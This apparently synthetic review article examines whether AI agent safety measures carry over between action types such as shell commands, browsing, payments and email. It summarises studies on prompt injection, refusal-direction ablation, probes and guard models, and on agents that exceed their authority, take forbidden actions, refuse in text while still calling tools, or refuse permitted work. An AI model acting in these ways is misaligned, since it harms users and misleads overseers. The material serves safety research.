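# Do safety interventions in an AI agent carry over from one type of action to another?

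## Agents, action types and what it means for a safety measure to carry over

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its outputs can change things outside the conversation. One model may run shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system), browse the web, make payments and send email. Researchers and developers usually build each safety measure on a narrow set of cases, such as chat requests or file operations. The measure may not work when the same model takes a different kind of action, and few studies have directly tested whether it does.

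Agents also act more than they used to. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 publicly released agent tools and sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and "action" tools that change something outside the model. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, though downloads don't measure how often agents call a tool once it is installed. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions are growing fast.

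### One errand, four tool calls

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to reorder printer toner. The agent has to check the stock file, find the price on the supplier's website, pay, and email the receipt to a colleague. It starts by using the shell to check the stock file. To do this, the model writes a tool call, a short block of structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as `{"name": "bash", "input": {"command": "grep toner stock.csv"}}`. The command runs only when the surrounding software executes it and adds the output ("toner, 1 left") to the text the model works from. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation for the Claude models, states: "The model never runs anything on its own." Each call also carries an identifier so that the software can match results to requests, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*.

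The next call specifies a web-fetching tool and the supplier's address, and the software returns the text of the page. The third specifies a payment tool, a payee and an amount. The last specifies an email tool, a recipient, a subject and a message. The four steps are alike for the model, which writes text and receives text back each time. They differ in what the arguments look like and what the software does with them.

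| | Shell command | Web page | Payment | Email |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Format | One free-form string in a command language | An address, or clicks and typing in a browser | A few fixed fields, such as payee and amount | Address fields plus free prose |
| Reversibility | Good for a file edit with a saved copy, poor for a deletion without one | Reading changes little; a submitted form may be permanent | A refund, if the payee or the bank cooperates | None once an outsider has the message |
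| Who is harmed | The machine's owner and anyone whose data is on it | The user, or the site if the agent posts or edits | The account holder | The recipient, or people whose details the message exposes |
| Where hostile content enters | Files and command output | The page itself | Invoices and transaction notes | Incoming messages |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly restoring the state before an action. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the person or program acting must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A private file edit can meet all three. An email to a customer fails the third, even if the agent deletes the stored message a second later. Similarly, restoring the stock file from a backup doesn't reverse the payment. The paper grades 536 real tools on a five-level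 reversibility scale, with 333 at the most reversible level and 115 at the least. These grades are rough, since only 75 of the 148 that Sufi later reviewed with AI assistance received the same rating again.

One reason for the disagreement is that a tool's name doesn't determine what a call does. The same shell tool can list files, erase them, fetch a web page or send mail. An action type is therefore a category of agent actions that act on the same kind of thing, whichever tool carries them out. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, a US government report on a workshop of about 140 experts, gives two other taxonomies, one by function and one by how much a tool can change and whether its surroundings are trusted. A coding agent in a trusted repository and an agent operating a whole computer on the open internet both have broad write access, so their permissions are similar, but their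 exposure to untrusted surroundings is very different. The difference between two action types can therefore be small or large.

The bottom row of the table concerns indirect prompt injection, in which content an agent reads contains hidden instructions meant to redirect it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the weakness to language models having no formal way to tell instructions from data. In the toner errand, the supplier's page might contain a line telling the agent to pay a different account. The attack would then enter through browsing and do its damage through the payment. Stein notes that agents in general are more likely to meet hostile instructions on the open web, but can act on them only if they have tools such as email or money transfer. A monitor that works on web pages but fails on payments could still stop this attack when the agent reads the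 page.

### The interventions

An intervention is any change meant to make the model act more safely, or any monitor meant to catch unsafe actions. In safety training, the most familiar kind, developers train the model further on example answers or on ratings of its answers, until it declines harmful requests and still helps with ordinary ones. Unlearning is training that aims to remove particular knowledge or abilities, such as knowledge useful for building a weapon. Both change the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it processes any input.

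Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text, without changing its weights. The activations at one layer form a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Steering adds or removes a direction in that space while the model runs.

The usual way to find such a direction is a difference of means. The best-known case is the refusal direction, which originates with Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations just after each instruction, averaged each group and subtracted:

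r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

Take a toy model with two activations instead of thousands. If the harmful mean is (3, 1) and the harmless mean is (1, 1), then r = (2, 0). Adding r to the activation of a harmless request, say (1.2, 0.5), gives (3.2, 0.5), which is where harmful requests normally lie. To remove the direction, one first scales r to length 1, giving r̂ = (1, 0), and then subtracts whatever part of the activation x lies along it:

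x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

A harmful request at (2.9, 0.5) becomes (0, 0.5), losing the feature that marked it as harmful. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate vector for every layer and several text positions, and kept the one that worked best on separate validation prompts. Across 13 open chat models, removing the direction sharply cut refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga.

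The direction depends on which two groups of requests are contrasted. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) computes a "harm direction" from harmful versus benign requests, much as Arditi and colleagues did. It reserves "refusal direction" for the contrast between refused and accepted harmful requests. Here "refusal direction" covers both, so it matters which contrast an experiment used. Referring to a single refusal direction is also a simplification, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions across 11 categories of refusal.

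In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 steering methods and baselines on two models and found that side effects, such as less fluent or less relevant answers, generally grew with the intended effect. Tan and colleagues (2024) found that a steering vector's effect can also weaken or even reverse on some inputs, which *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) treats as a safety concern.

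A probe is a small classifier that reads the same activations without changing them, for example to predict an unsafe action. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, averages over the text and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this takes little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. Google has deployed probes of this kind in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues also report that probes are fragile when the inputs change. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) leaves transfer to other deployed systems as an open problem.

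Finally, a guard model is a separate model that judges an agent's proposed action before the software executes it. *StepGuard* (2026) tests guards that judge tool calls this way. A guard has to interpret the tool call itself. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reassembling Distributed Risk* that this is a weakness because argument formats differ between tools and between agent frameworks, so a guard often needs adapting to each. Their defence instead compresses the conversation so far into a few learned vectors and feeds these to the agent's model before it writes its next action.

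### Three kinds of transfer

Transfer is the extent to which an intervention built on one action type keeps its effect on another without refitting. Researchers use the word for at least three different tests.

In a chat-to-tools test, the intervention comes from ordinary conversation and the test consists of tool calls. The request can stay word for word the same, but the model's output may now trigger an action. Refusals learned in chat often fail to carry over here, as Rodríguez and colleagues found in all eight models they examined. In a tool-to-tool test, the intervention and the test both involve tool calls. A team might fit a defence on file operations and then try it on payments, a held-out tool, meaning one not used to build the defence. This type of test most closely matches the question of whether a measure carries over between action types. A threat-to-threat test changes the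 source of the danger, for instance from a malicious user to a malicious web page, and the tools may stay the same.

Two benchmarks that recur in this literature differ in where the harmful request comes from. In *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), the user asks for harm. It has 110 explicitly malicious tasks (440 with variants) in 11 harm categories such as fraud and cybercrime, and the score depends on both whether the agent refuses and how much of the task it completes. AgentDojo has a well-meaning user and hides the attack in content that the tools return. It combines 97 ordinary tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases in four suites: banking, Slack (a workplace messaging service), travel and workspace (email, calendar and cloud files).

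Studies often change several things at once. Dai and colleagues trained their defence on 55 file-system tasks in which a user spreads a harmful goal over several requests. They then tested it on eight held-out tool domains under the same threat, which is a tool-to-tool test. They also tested it on AgentDojo, which changes the threat, the tools and the software around the model, so a weaker result there cannot be attributed to the threat alone.

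### Measuring how much carries over

Most of these studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test tasks in which the harmful goal is achieved. Action types start from different rates, so comparing how many percentage points a defence takes off each is misleading. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 356 tasks with no added defence. Among tasks where the agent got far enough to meet the danger, unsafe behaviour ranged from 59% to 75% across models when the task involved browsing, and from 45% to 70% when it involved messaging. Some of that gap may come from the tasks rather than the tools, but any defence tested on both would still start from different rates.

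A relative reduction corrects for this:

relative reduction = 1 − (attack success rate with the defence ÷ attack success rate without it)

It gives the share of previously successful attacks that the defence eliminates, on balance. A transfer ratio then compares the new action type with the original:

transfer ratio = relative reduction on the new action type ÷ relative reduction on the original

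Here is an invented case, a defence built on shell commands and then tried unchanged on payments and email.

| Action type | Without defence | With defence | Drop in points | Relative reduction | Transfer ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shell (original) | 60% | 12% | 48 | 0.80 | – |
| Payments | 20% | 8% | 12 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Email | 80% | 44% | 36 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The defence carried over better to payments than to email, since it removed 60% of successful attacks on payments and 45% on email. The attack success rate fell by three times as many percentage points on email, but on payments it was only 20% to begin with.

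Yang and colleagues use the same ratio for steering across languages. They divide the improvement on prompts in four other languages by the improvement in English, because the unsteered model scores better in some languages than in others.

How well a defence appears to transfer depends heavily on whether we compare percentage-point drops or relative reductions in attack success. On the Qwen3.5-9B model, Dai and colleagues' defence cut attack success from 62.2% to 5.5% on the threat it was built for, and from 20.7% to 13.1% on AgentDojo. The second drop, in percentage points, is only 13% of the first. The relative reductions are 0.91 and 0.37, which gives a transfer ratio of 0.40. That is still a large loss of protection, but considerably smaller than the raw drops suggest.

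The ratio is unstable when few attacks succeed without a defence. With no defence, only 4.1% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Gemma-4-E4B, another model in the same study. One defence lowered this to 3.5% and another raised it to 4.7%, which gives relative reductions of about +0.15 and −0.15 from what may be a handful of cases. The ratio also doesn't account for severity. In the invented example, the 8% of payment attacks that still succeed could easily do more harm than the 12% of shell attacks, if most of those shell attacks touch files with backups.

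Neither measure means much without results on harmless tasks. A defence that blocked every tool call would have a relative reduction of 1 on every action type, and so a perfect transfer ratio, but the agent would be unusable. Testers therefore also report the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases that a defence wrongly flags or blocks) or the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes. On Qwen3.5-9B, a rival defence called MAGE cut AgentDojo attack success from 20.7% to 1.2%, far lower than with Dai and colleagues' method, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 83.5% to 69.1%.

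Harmless tasks also help show whether an attack failed only because the agent is bad at using the tool. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones could not carry out the attacker's instructions even when the injection worked. So an intervention that damages a model's ability to make payments will lower the success rate of payment attacks, which looks just like transfer. AgentHarm pairs each malicious task with a harmless one on the same topic, so testers can check for such damage. They have to run this check on the new action type, because a probe threshold that rarely flags harmless shell commands could still flag half of all ordinary payments.

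## Theoretical reasons to expect transfer or its failure

There are two arguments that a safety measure will lose much of its effect on a new type of action. One is that safe behaviour is harder to learn from examples than behaviour that only completes the task. The other is that whether an action is harmful often depends on what the user permitted, which the text of the action doesn't show. The opposing hypothesis is that models represent harm in much the same way whatever the action, so one intervention could cover all types.

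### Safe behaviour changes more sharply between tasks

Agents often complete a new task but fail to do it safely. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, asked whether better training would fix this or whether safety is inherently harder to generalise. They conclude that the difficulty is at least partly inherent, because how to do a task safely depends on the task in a more complicated way than how to do it at all.

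In one of their experiments, for example, an agent updates a company's sales records and must notify the user before it saves a deal worth more than $5,000. Without the rule, recording a $4,900 deal and a $5,100 deal takes the same steps except for the number the agent types. With the rule, the second deal needs an extra message before the save, so a small change in the task calls for a different sequence of actions.

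The Lipschitz constant measures how sharply the right behaviour changes when the task changes slightly. For a function f that maps each task to the right behaviour, it is the largest value, over all pairs of tasks, of

‖f(task 1) − f(task 2)‖ ÷ ‖task 1 − task 2‖

where the double bars measure size. If the constant is 2, moving the task by 0.1 changes the right behaviour by at most 0.2. If it is 50, the change can be as large as 5. So a model that has learned one task perfectly, and repeats its answer on a task 0.1 away, could be wrong by 25 times as much in the second case. A high constant doesn't prove that a function is hard to learn, since the steep part may cover very few tasks. Slutzky and colleagues rely on earlier learning theory for that link.

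They proved their result for linear control, which is far simpler than a language model using tools. A controller repeatedly observes the state of a system, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and chooses an action. The next state is

next state = A × state + B × action + D × disturbance

The matrix A describes how the system moves by itself, B how actions affect it, and D how outside disturbances affect it. A task is a matrix Q, which sets the penalty for each kind of deviation from the target state. The matrix R, which penalises large actions, is the same for every task. The best controller for each task multiplies the current state by a matrix K, so a model has to learn the mapping from Q to K.

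The "unsafe" controller maximises expected reward when disturbances are random and average out to zero. The "safe" controller maximises reward in the worst case, when the disturbances can take any values within a fixed total budget. Safety here therefore means coping with trouble and has nothing to do with refusing requests. Theorem 1 compares the two mappings:

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ ÷ [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_unsafe)

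Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a state in one step. It has to be below 1 so that the system settles if left alone. ‖B‖ measures the strength of the controls in the same way, and ‖R⁻¹‖ is large when actions are lightly penalized. The alignment factor α, which is at most 1, measures how closely the slowest-settling part of the system matches the part where control is strongest and most lightly penalized.

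If ‖B‖, ‖R⁻¹‖ and α all equal 1, the steepness of the unsafe mapping is at most 6‖A‖ and that of the safe mapping is at least 1. The coefficient is the ratio of these bounds, 1 ÷ (6‖A‖). At ‖A‖ = 0.1, the safe mapping is therefore at least 1.67 times as steep as the unsafe one. The coefficient falls to 1 at about ‖A‖ = 0.167. At ‖A‖ = 0.25 it is only 0.67, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe mapping is steeper. Above roughly 0.26, one of the theorem's conditions fails and it no longer applies.

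The guarantee thus covers only systems that settle quickly without a controller. The coefficient can grow without limit as ‖A‖ approaches zero, but this is because the unsafe controller then does almost nothing on any task. The simulations are more persuasive, because the estimated ratio stayed above one across randomly generated systems, including many that violated the theorem's conditions. When Slutzky and colleagues trained a neural network to predict K from Q, its average squared error on new tasks, relative to the size of the right answer, was about 12.7% for the safe mapping and 0.14% for the unsafe one.

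They found the same pattern with a simulated drone. On familiar target positions, students copied both safe and unsafe teachers almost perfectly. On new positions, their error rose to 0.25% with the unsafe teacher, 1.4% with a teacher that steered around no-fly zones, and 1.9% with one that had learned to handle wind.

The agent in their customer-records experiment is the most similar to the agents in this literature. The student, a Llama model with about one billion parameters, operated the records system through a text version of a web browser. It learned by copying a GPT-5.2 teacher on 24 kinds of task, such as creating an account or updating a contact, and was then tested on six new kinds. The safe teacher's prompt contained seven rules, such as to notify the user before saving personal data and to warn before entering a phone number that didn't have ten digits. The unsafe teacher's prompt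 contained only the task. The error is the percentage of steps on which the student's action didn't exactly match the teacher's.

| Teacher | Error on training tasks (new runs) | Error on unseen tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Unsafe | 15.77 | 16.93 |

The safe student did about 9.5 points worse on unseen tasks, and the unsafe student about 1.2 points worse. These figures are based on mismatches with the teacher's actions, not on broken rules, so some of the gap may be an artefact of the measure. The safe teacher's warnings are free text, and a correct warning in different words counts as an error. Most other actions are clicks and form entries, which are easier to match exactly.

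The study has other limits. It covers only imitation learning, in which a student copies a teacher's actions. A student that practised and received feedback on its mistakes might generalise better. The model has one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Most importantly, the new tasks used the same application and browser commands as the old ones, so the study didn't test transfer from one tool to another. Transfer from customer records to payments would probably be harder still, but neither the theorem nor the experiments establish that.

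The student also never saw the rules. It had to work them out from examples, while its teacher could read them.

### Harm that the action's text does not show

Li and Zhao (2026) make a broader argument in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*. They say chat safety deals with harm in the text itself, such as instructions for making a weapon, which are dangerous whoever asked for them. In principle, a model can learn to recognise such text from labelled examples and prevent the harm by not writing it. But the harm of an agent's action, they argue, depends on the authority the user granted.

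Take the toner errand again. A call that pays the supplier $60 is fine if the office manager asked the agent to buy toner, and wrong if she asked only for the price. The call has the same text both times, so no function of that text can give the right verdict in both cases. Li and Zhao write auth(a) for the authority that an action a exercises and A for the authority the user granted. The action is acceptable in this respect only if

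auth(a) ⊆ A

that is, if everything the action does falls within what the user allowed. They add a second hidden property, which is where the instruction came from. A payment that the user requested can look exactly like one that a malicious web page requested.

If this is right, refusal is a poor basis for agent safety. An agent that needs to read one folder might use a tool limited to that folder or one with access to the whole account. It complies with the request either way, so a benchmark that only counts refusals gives both choices the same score. Li and Zhao report that models tend to choose the broader tool, partly because it often needs fewer arguments (in this case, no folder name). This tendency should vary across action types, since it depends on how developers designed the tools.

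Li and Zhao expect a model trained on safety examples to learn surface features, such as suspicious words, and to fail when an attack lacks them. They describe a model trained against prompt injection that rejected over 90% of attacks on a standard benchmark. But when a retrieved document included a request to demonstrate an account-deletion feature "as part of QA testing", the model deleted the account. It carried out 78% of attacks of this kind. They propose a separate program that checks every tool call against the permissions the user granted. They conclude that developers cannot build action safety into a model's weights at all.

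The toner example isn't enough to establish that conclusion. It shows that the *output* doesn't reveal what the user allowed, but training would be hopeless only if the *input* lacked this information too. Li and Zhao assert that it is missing from the input, but the office manager's request is in the input and states whether she wanted a purchase or a price. Their own account-deletion case is also evidence against this. The model refused that request before the extra training, when it was given the same text, so the text must have contained enough information for it to get this right.

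### When the context states the limits

Several experiments have put the missing information into the context. In the cleanest, *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models ordinary jobs in ten simulated domains, including customer refunds, procurement and cloud recovery. Partway through each job, an action the operator had forbidden became available, though a permitted way to finish remained. In 250 runs, the software had replaced the conversation so far with a summary that left out the operator's limits, and agents took the forbidden action in 62% of them. In the other 250 runs, the limits stayed in the context and no agent broke them.

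In four of the domains, Ying and colleagues also tried a summary that kept the limits. Violations stayed at 0%, compared with 87% when the summary dropped them, so shortening the history was not itself the problem. This supports Li and Zhao's premise, since an agent can't respect a limit it no longer has. But it counts heavily against their conclusion, because the same model, with unchanged weights, behaved well in all ten domains when it could read the limits.

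The zero probably makes agents look safer than they are, however. In an earlier part of the same study, which covered six other domains including email and calendars, agents broke limits they could see in 9.3% of runs where a forbidden action was available. Ying and colleagues also stated the limits explicitly, which users rarely do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to infer the limits from an ordinary request. In one task, the user asks for help with a compilation error and suggests consulting a forum, and the agent posts the user's code there. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs across ten domains. Setting the models to reason for longer made no overall difference. Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped less often (14.0% against 21.6%), although this is only a correlation.

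Agents seem to have more trouble noticing that a limit applies than obeying it. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) scores agents on pairs of tasks, one authorised and one not. On 12 such tasks, telling four models which checks to make, but not how the checks would turn out, raised their success rates from 30.6–86.1% to at least 97.2%. *SEAM* (2026) found something similar for dangers that an agent could discover only by reading the screen. When open models did not reason first, they took the harmful action in 70.9–91.6% of tasks. Adding one sentence describing the hazard to the user's instruction cut this to 1.1–22.0% for general-purpose models. The sentence had little effect on two models built to operate computers, which still took the harmful action in 71.6% and 50.7% of tasks.

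Models can also refuse an action that the context authorises. *SudoBench* (2026) pairs each authorised request with an unauthorised one that looks identical without the context. Adding the context cut the share of pairs in which models carried out both requests from 55.2% to 13.6%, but the share in which they carried out neither stayed at 34–37%. Some models refused permitted requests because the material was, for example, personnel data, without mentioning the permission. This is the reliance on surface features that Li and Zhao describe, and it persists even when the context includes the permission.

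How options are presented to an agent also affects which ones it chooses. In *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), agents sharing a computer system exceeded their assigned role only when the software listed an action that would do so among their options. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), labelling each tool with its privilege level reduced how often agents chose over-powerful tools by up to half. On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the switch to a stronger tool until the ordinary ones had failed.

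*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that general safety training doesn't reliably lead models to choose the least powerful adequate tool, but that further training on this choice substantially reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) puts permission labels in the input and makes the model reason about them before it answers or calls a tool.

Li and Zhao are therefore right that nobody can judge an action from its text alone, but wrong to rule out safety in the model's weights. Their argument does change what has to carry over between action types. A model's general habit of following stated limits can apply to refunds as well as to databases without refitting, but someone has to supply the limits themselves for each kind of action. Li and Zhao's external checker needs these limits too, and they list how to specify authority for open-ended tasks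 as an unsolved problem.

### One representation of harm for every action

If a model internally represents harmful actions the same way whether it is writing a shell command or an email, an intervention that acts on that representation should work for both.

The best evidence that different kinds of harmful answers rely on a shared mechanism comes from Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They estimated how much each weight in a model contributed to harmful answers, then set the top contributors to zero, except those that also mattered for harmless tasks. Removing about 0.0005–0.001% of a model's weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even under attacks that normally defeat safety training. They then chose the weights using one category of harm and tested on another, excluding requests that belonged to both.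 Removing weights chosen from requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

All of this evidence comes from chat, so it shows transfer between topics but not between tools. An agent can pay the wrong account without writing any harmful text, and the weights that Orgad and colleagues removed may play no part in such an action. After losing the ability to fulfil harmful requests, their models could still recognise them and explain the risks, so recognising harm and producing it are partly separate inside a model. A probe that detects whether a model recognises harm could therefore transfer quite differently from an intervention that stops the model producing it.

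A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether the representation really is shared. Suppose harmful shell commands differ from harmless ones by a shift of size s in the activations, along a direction r₁ of length 1. Harmful payments differ by an equally large shift along another direction, r₂. A probe that reads along r₁ then picks up a signal on payments of

s × (r₁ · r₂) = s × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. If r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the probe keeps 60% of its signal. If the directions coincide it keeps everything, and if they are at right angles it keeps nothing. Even with a perfect match the alarm threshold may need resetting, since ordinary payments may sit further along r₁ than ordinary shell commands do.

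Researchers have since measured some of these angles. Jiao and Anderson (2026) found in *Agent Safety From Within* that the directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use are nearly perpendicular. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), an early attempt to use harm representations for both chat and tools, trained models to disrupt their own harmful processing. It added examples of harmful tool calls to the training data instead of relying on transfer from the chat examples. The paper notes that protection against a category of harm depends largely on how close that category is to the training examples.

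### What each account predicts

| Account | A measure fitted on shell commands and tried on payments | What should help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe behaviour changes sharply with the task | Safety falls more than ordinary competence, and can fall further as the tasks grow less alike | Describing tasks in a way that makes the safe action easier to predict |
| The action's text doesn't show the authority granted | The measure works only where dangerous payments resemble dangerous commands on the surface | Stating the limits in the context, or checking each call outside the model |
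| The model has one representation of harm | The measure works about equally well, perhaps with a new threshold | Finding that representation once and acting on it everywhere |

The accounts are more compatible than they appear in the table. Dai and colleagues' file-system defence remained effective on the held-out tool domains, which best fits the shared-representation account. But the user's harmful goal was visible to the model in the conversation, so the result is also consistent with Li and Zhao's argument, which predicts failure where the text contains no such evidence.

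Telling these accounts apart requires a test that keeps the action the same and changes only the permission. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) ran such a test in *The Agent Knew* and found that a simple readout of the activations separates authorised from unauthorised versions of an action. The readout still detected violations in task families it was not fitted on, with an AUROC of 0.81 (the chance that a detector scores a random unsafe case above a random safe one, where 0.5 is guessing). This suggests that models may have a shared representation of permission, separate from any representation of harmful content. An intervention that relied on this representation would still need accurate information in the context about what the user had allowed.

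## The same model measured in chat, through tools and in deployed products

Safety training that works in chat loses much of its effect on many models when they act through tools. Researchers can measure this loss from a model's behavior alone, by keeping the model fixed and changing only how it acts. The loss varies widely between models, and the same model can be reliably safe in some types of action but not in others.

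### From chatbot to browser agent

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) made an early comparison of chat and tool use in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*. They wrote 100 harmful tasks for a web-browsing agent and paired each with a chat request that had the same aim. The browser version added only the details an agent needs to finish the job, such as an address to send a harmful message to. The requests were plain, with no attempt to trick the model. GPT-4o went along with 12% of the chat requests and attempted 74% of the browser tasks.

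Refusals dropped much less in other models, and least in Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1. Agents built on these two attempted only 11% and 10% of the browser tasks.

To find the cause, Kumar and colleagues put a web page of about 25,000 tokens (word fragments) in front of each chat request, which made Gemini 1.5 more compliant but not the other models. Giving the chat models dummy tools, such as one for sending email, made little difference. That result may not hold more widely, because Rodríguez and colleagues later found that much of the change in refusals appears as soon as a tool is available. Kumar and colleagues suspected that developers had left agent settings out of their safety training.

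These models date from 2024, but two papers from 2026 still report a gap. *Tool Specifications Matter* reports a refusal rate of 58% for harmful requests in chat format and 3% for the same requests in agent format. *Behavior Beyond Text* reports that for up to 66% of the requests refused in chat, tool behaviour did not match the refusal.

### Refusing in words while acting

Kumar and colleagues noticed that some agents said they couldn't help and then took the next step anyway. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) set out to count such cases. In February 2026 they tested six models in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each field had four or five mock tools, such as one for querying clinical data, and the records behind them contained invented personal details. The researchers used seven scenarios per field to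 try to get the model to take a forbidden action, usually retrieving sensitive data. Two were direct requests, and the other five used known techniques for talking a model out of refusing.

Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text and the tool calls separately:

- text-safe = the final answer contains a refusal and none of the planted personal details
- call-safe = the model attempted no forbidden tool call
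- GAP = text-safe but not call-safe
- LEAK = not call-safe, and the final answer contains planted details

Suppose a user asks for every patient record in a drug trial. If the model queries the records and then writes that it can't share them, the run is a GAP case. If it queries the records and prints them, the run is a LEAK. A model that never refuses anything has a GAP rate of zero, so a low rate is a good sign only if most runs are also call-safe.

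Every scenario ran under three system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. One was neutral, one told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and one urged it to call tools proactively. The percentages in the table are calculated from the runs with harmful requests.

| Model | Call-safe, neutral prompt | Call-safe, safety prompt | Call-safe, tool-encouraging prompt | GAP, safety prompt |
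| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 4 |

The safety prompt helped all six models, but each still produced some GAP cases under it. There were 219 in total, about 5% of roughly 4,500 runs. Among runs where the text was safe, the rate ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 79% of the runs where its text was safe (211 of 266).

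Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final answer, which a model writes after all its tool calls. In some of the 219 cases, the model may have looked up the records, recognised the problem and declined to pass them on. Such a late refusal can prevent the most serious harm from a database query, but it can't undo a payment or a sent email. The same GAP rate can therefore reflect quite different levels of harm for different action types.

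Other cases look worse. GPT-5.2 sometimes redacted sensitive details in its text but put the real values, including social security numbers, into the tool call. In one infrastructure run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the request was an attempt to manipulate it, but still tried to read four production passwords and keys. It reasoned that the access controls would determine whether the user had permission.

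Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that writing text and choosing tool calls are partly separate processes, and that safety training has mainly shaped the first. Their experiment has no chat-only condition, since the text and the calls come from the same run with the same tools. It therefore shows that an agent's words don't reliably predict its actions, which is a slightly different problem from chat refusals failing to carry over to tool calls.

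Claude's high score comes largely from not using tools. It made no tool call in 74% of neutral runs, against 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models was call-safe only 11–24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute Claude's advantage mainly to this avoidance rather than to better judgement. That seems too harsh, because the requests were harmful and making no call was often the right response. Avoiding tools would be a fault only if Claude also did so on legitimate requests. The 3,887 control runs can't show whether it did, because the study counted forbidden calls in them, not completed tasks.

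Results also differed between fields, each of which had its own tools. With the neutral prompt, the average call-safe rate was 20% in education and 21% in infrastructure, but 54% in law and 56% in employment. Claude's rate ranged from 49% in infrastructure to 98% in employment. This is some evidence that safety varies from tool to tool, although the requests also differed between fields.

Cartagena and Teixeira's figures contradict their claim that no model reverses the order of difficulty. Employment and law were the two safest fields for every model, but infrastructure was the least safe for Claude and the third safest for GPT-5.2. Law also produced 108 of the 219 GAP cases. Mentions of privilege and confidentiality reliably led models to refuse in text but did not stop them from making the tool calls.

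In a third of the runs, runtime rules enforced by software outside the model blocked forbidden calls and removed personal details from what the tools returned. With the neutral prompt, these rules cut the share of runs with a LEAK by 6 percentage points for Claude and by as much as 31 for GLM-4.7. They had no measurable effect on the share of runs in which the model attempted a forbidden call, though the study could have missed an effect smaller than 10–13 points.

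The lack of deterrence isn't surprising, because the rules were invisible to a model until they blocked a call, and by then the run already counted as unsafe. The reduction in leaks is the more useful result, since leaks fell for all six models regardless of how well their own training carried over. But the rules don't transfer automatically from one field to another; Cartagena and Teixeira wrote five or six for each.

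*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models for the same mismatch between words and actions. It gave them 108 plainly unethical workplace requests, such as filtering women out of a list of job candidates, and 21 ordinary office tools. Varying the language, the social pressure and the system prompt produced 194,400 runs. In 16,822 of them, the model made a tool call that did more than look something up. Of those runs, 8.57% combined a harmful call with a refusal or an ethical objection. In one, Qwen3-14B attempted a bribe while objecting that it was illegal.

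That is about 1,440 runs, or 0.7% of the total, because in most runs the models made no substantive call. The share was 50% for Llama 4 Scout (137 of 272 calls) and about 1% for GPT-4.1. It is undefined for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which made no substantive calls.

The overall figure is also imprecise. A judge model, o4-mini, sorted the cases, and a researcher labelled 83 Portuguese ones by hand as a check. Only two-thirds of the cases the judge put in this category belonged there, and it missed some others. Correcting for both kinds of error gives about 12.9%, with a 95% interval from 4.9% to 24.1%.

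When Bonás and colleagues replayed the tool calls in a simulated company, those that came with a refusal or objection changed something almost as often as substantive calls overall (69% compared with 74%).

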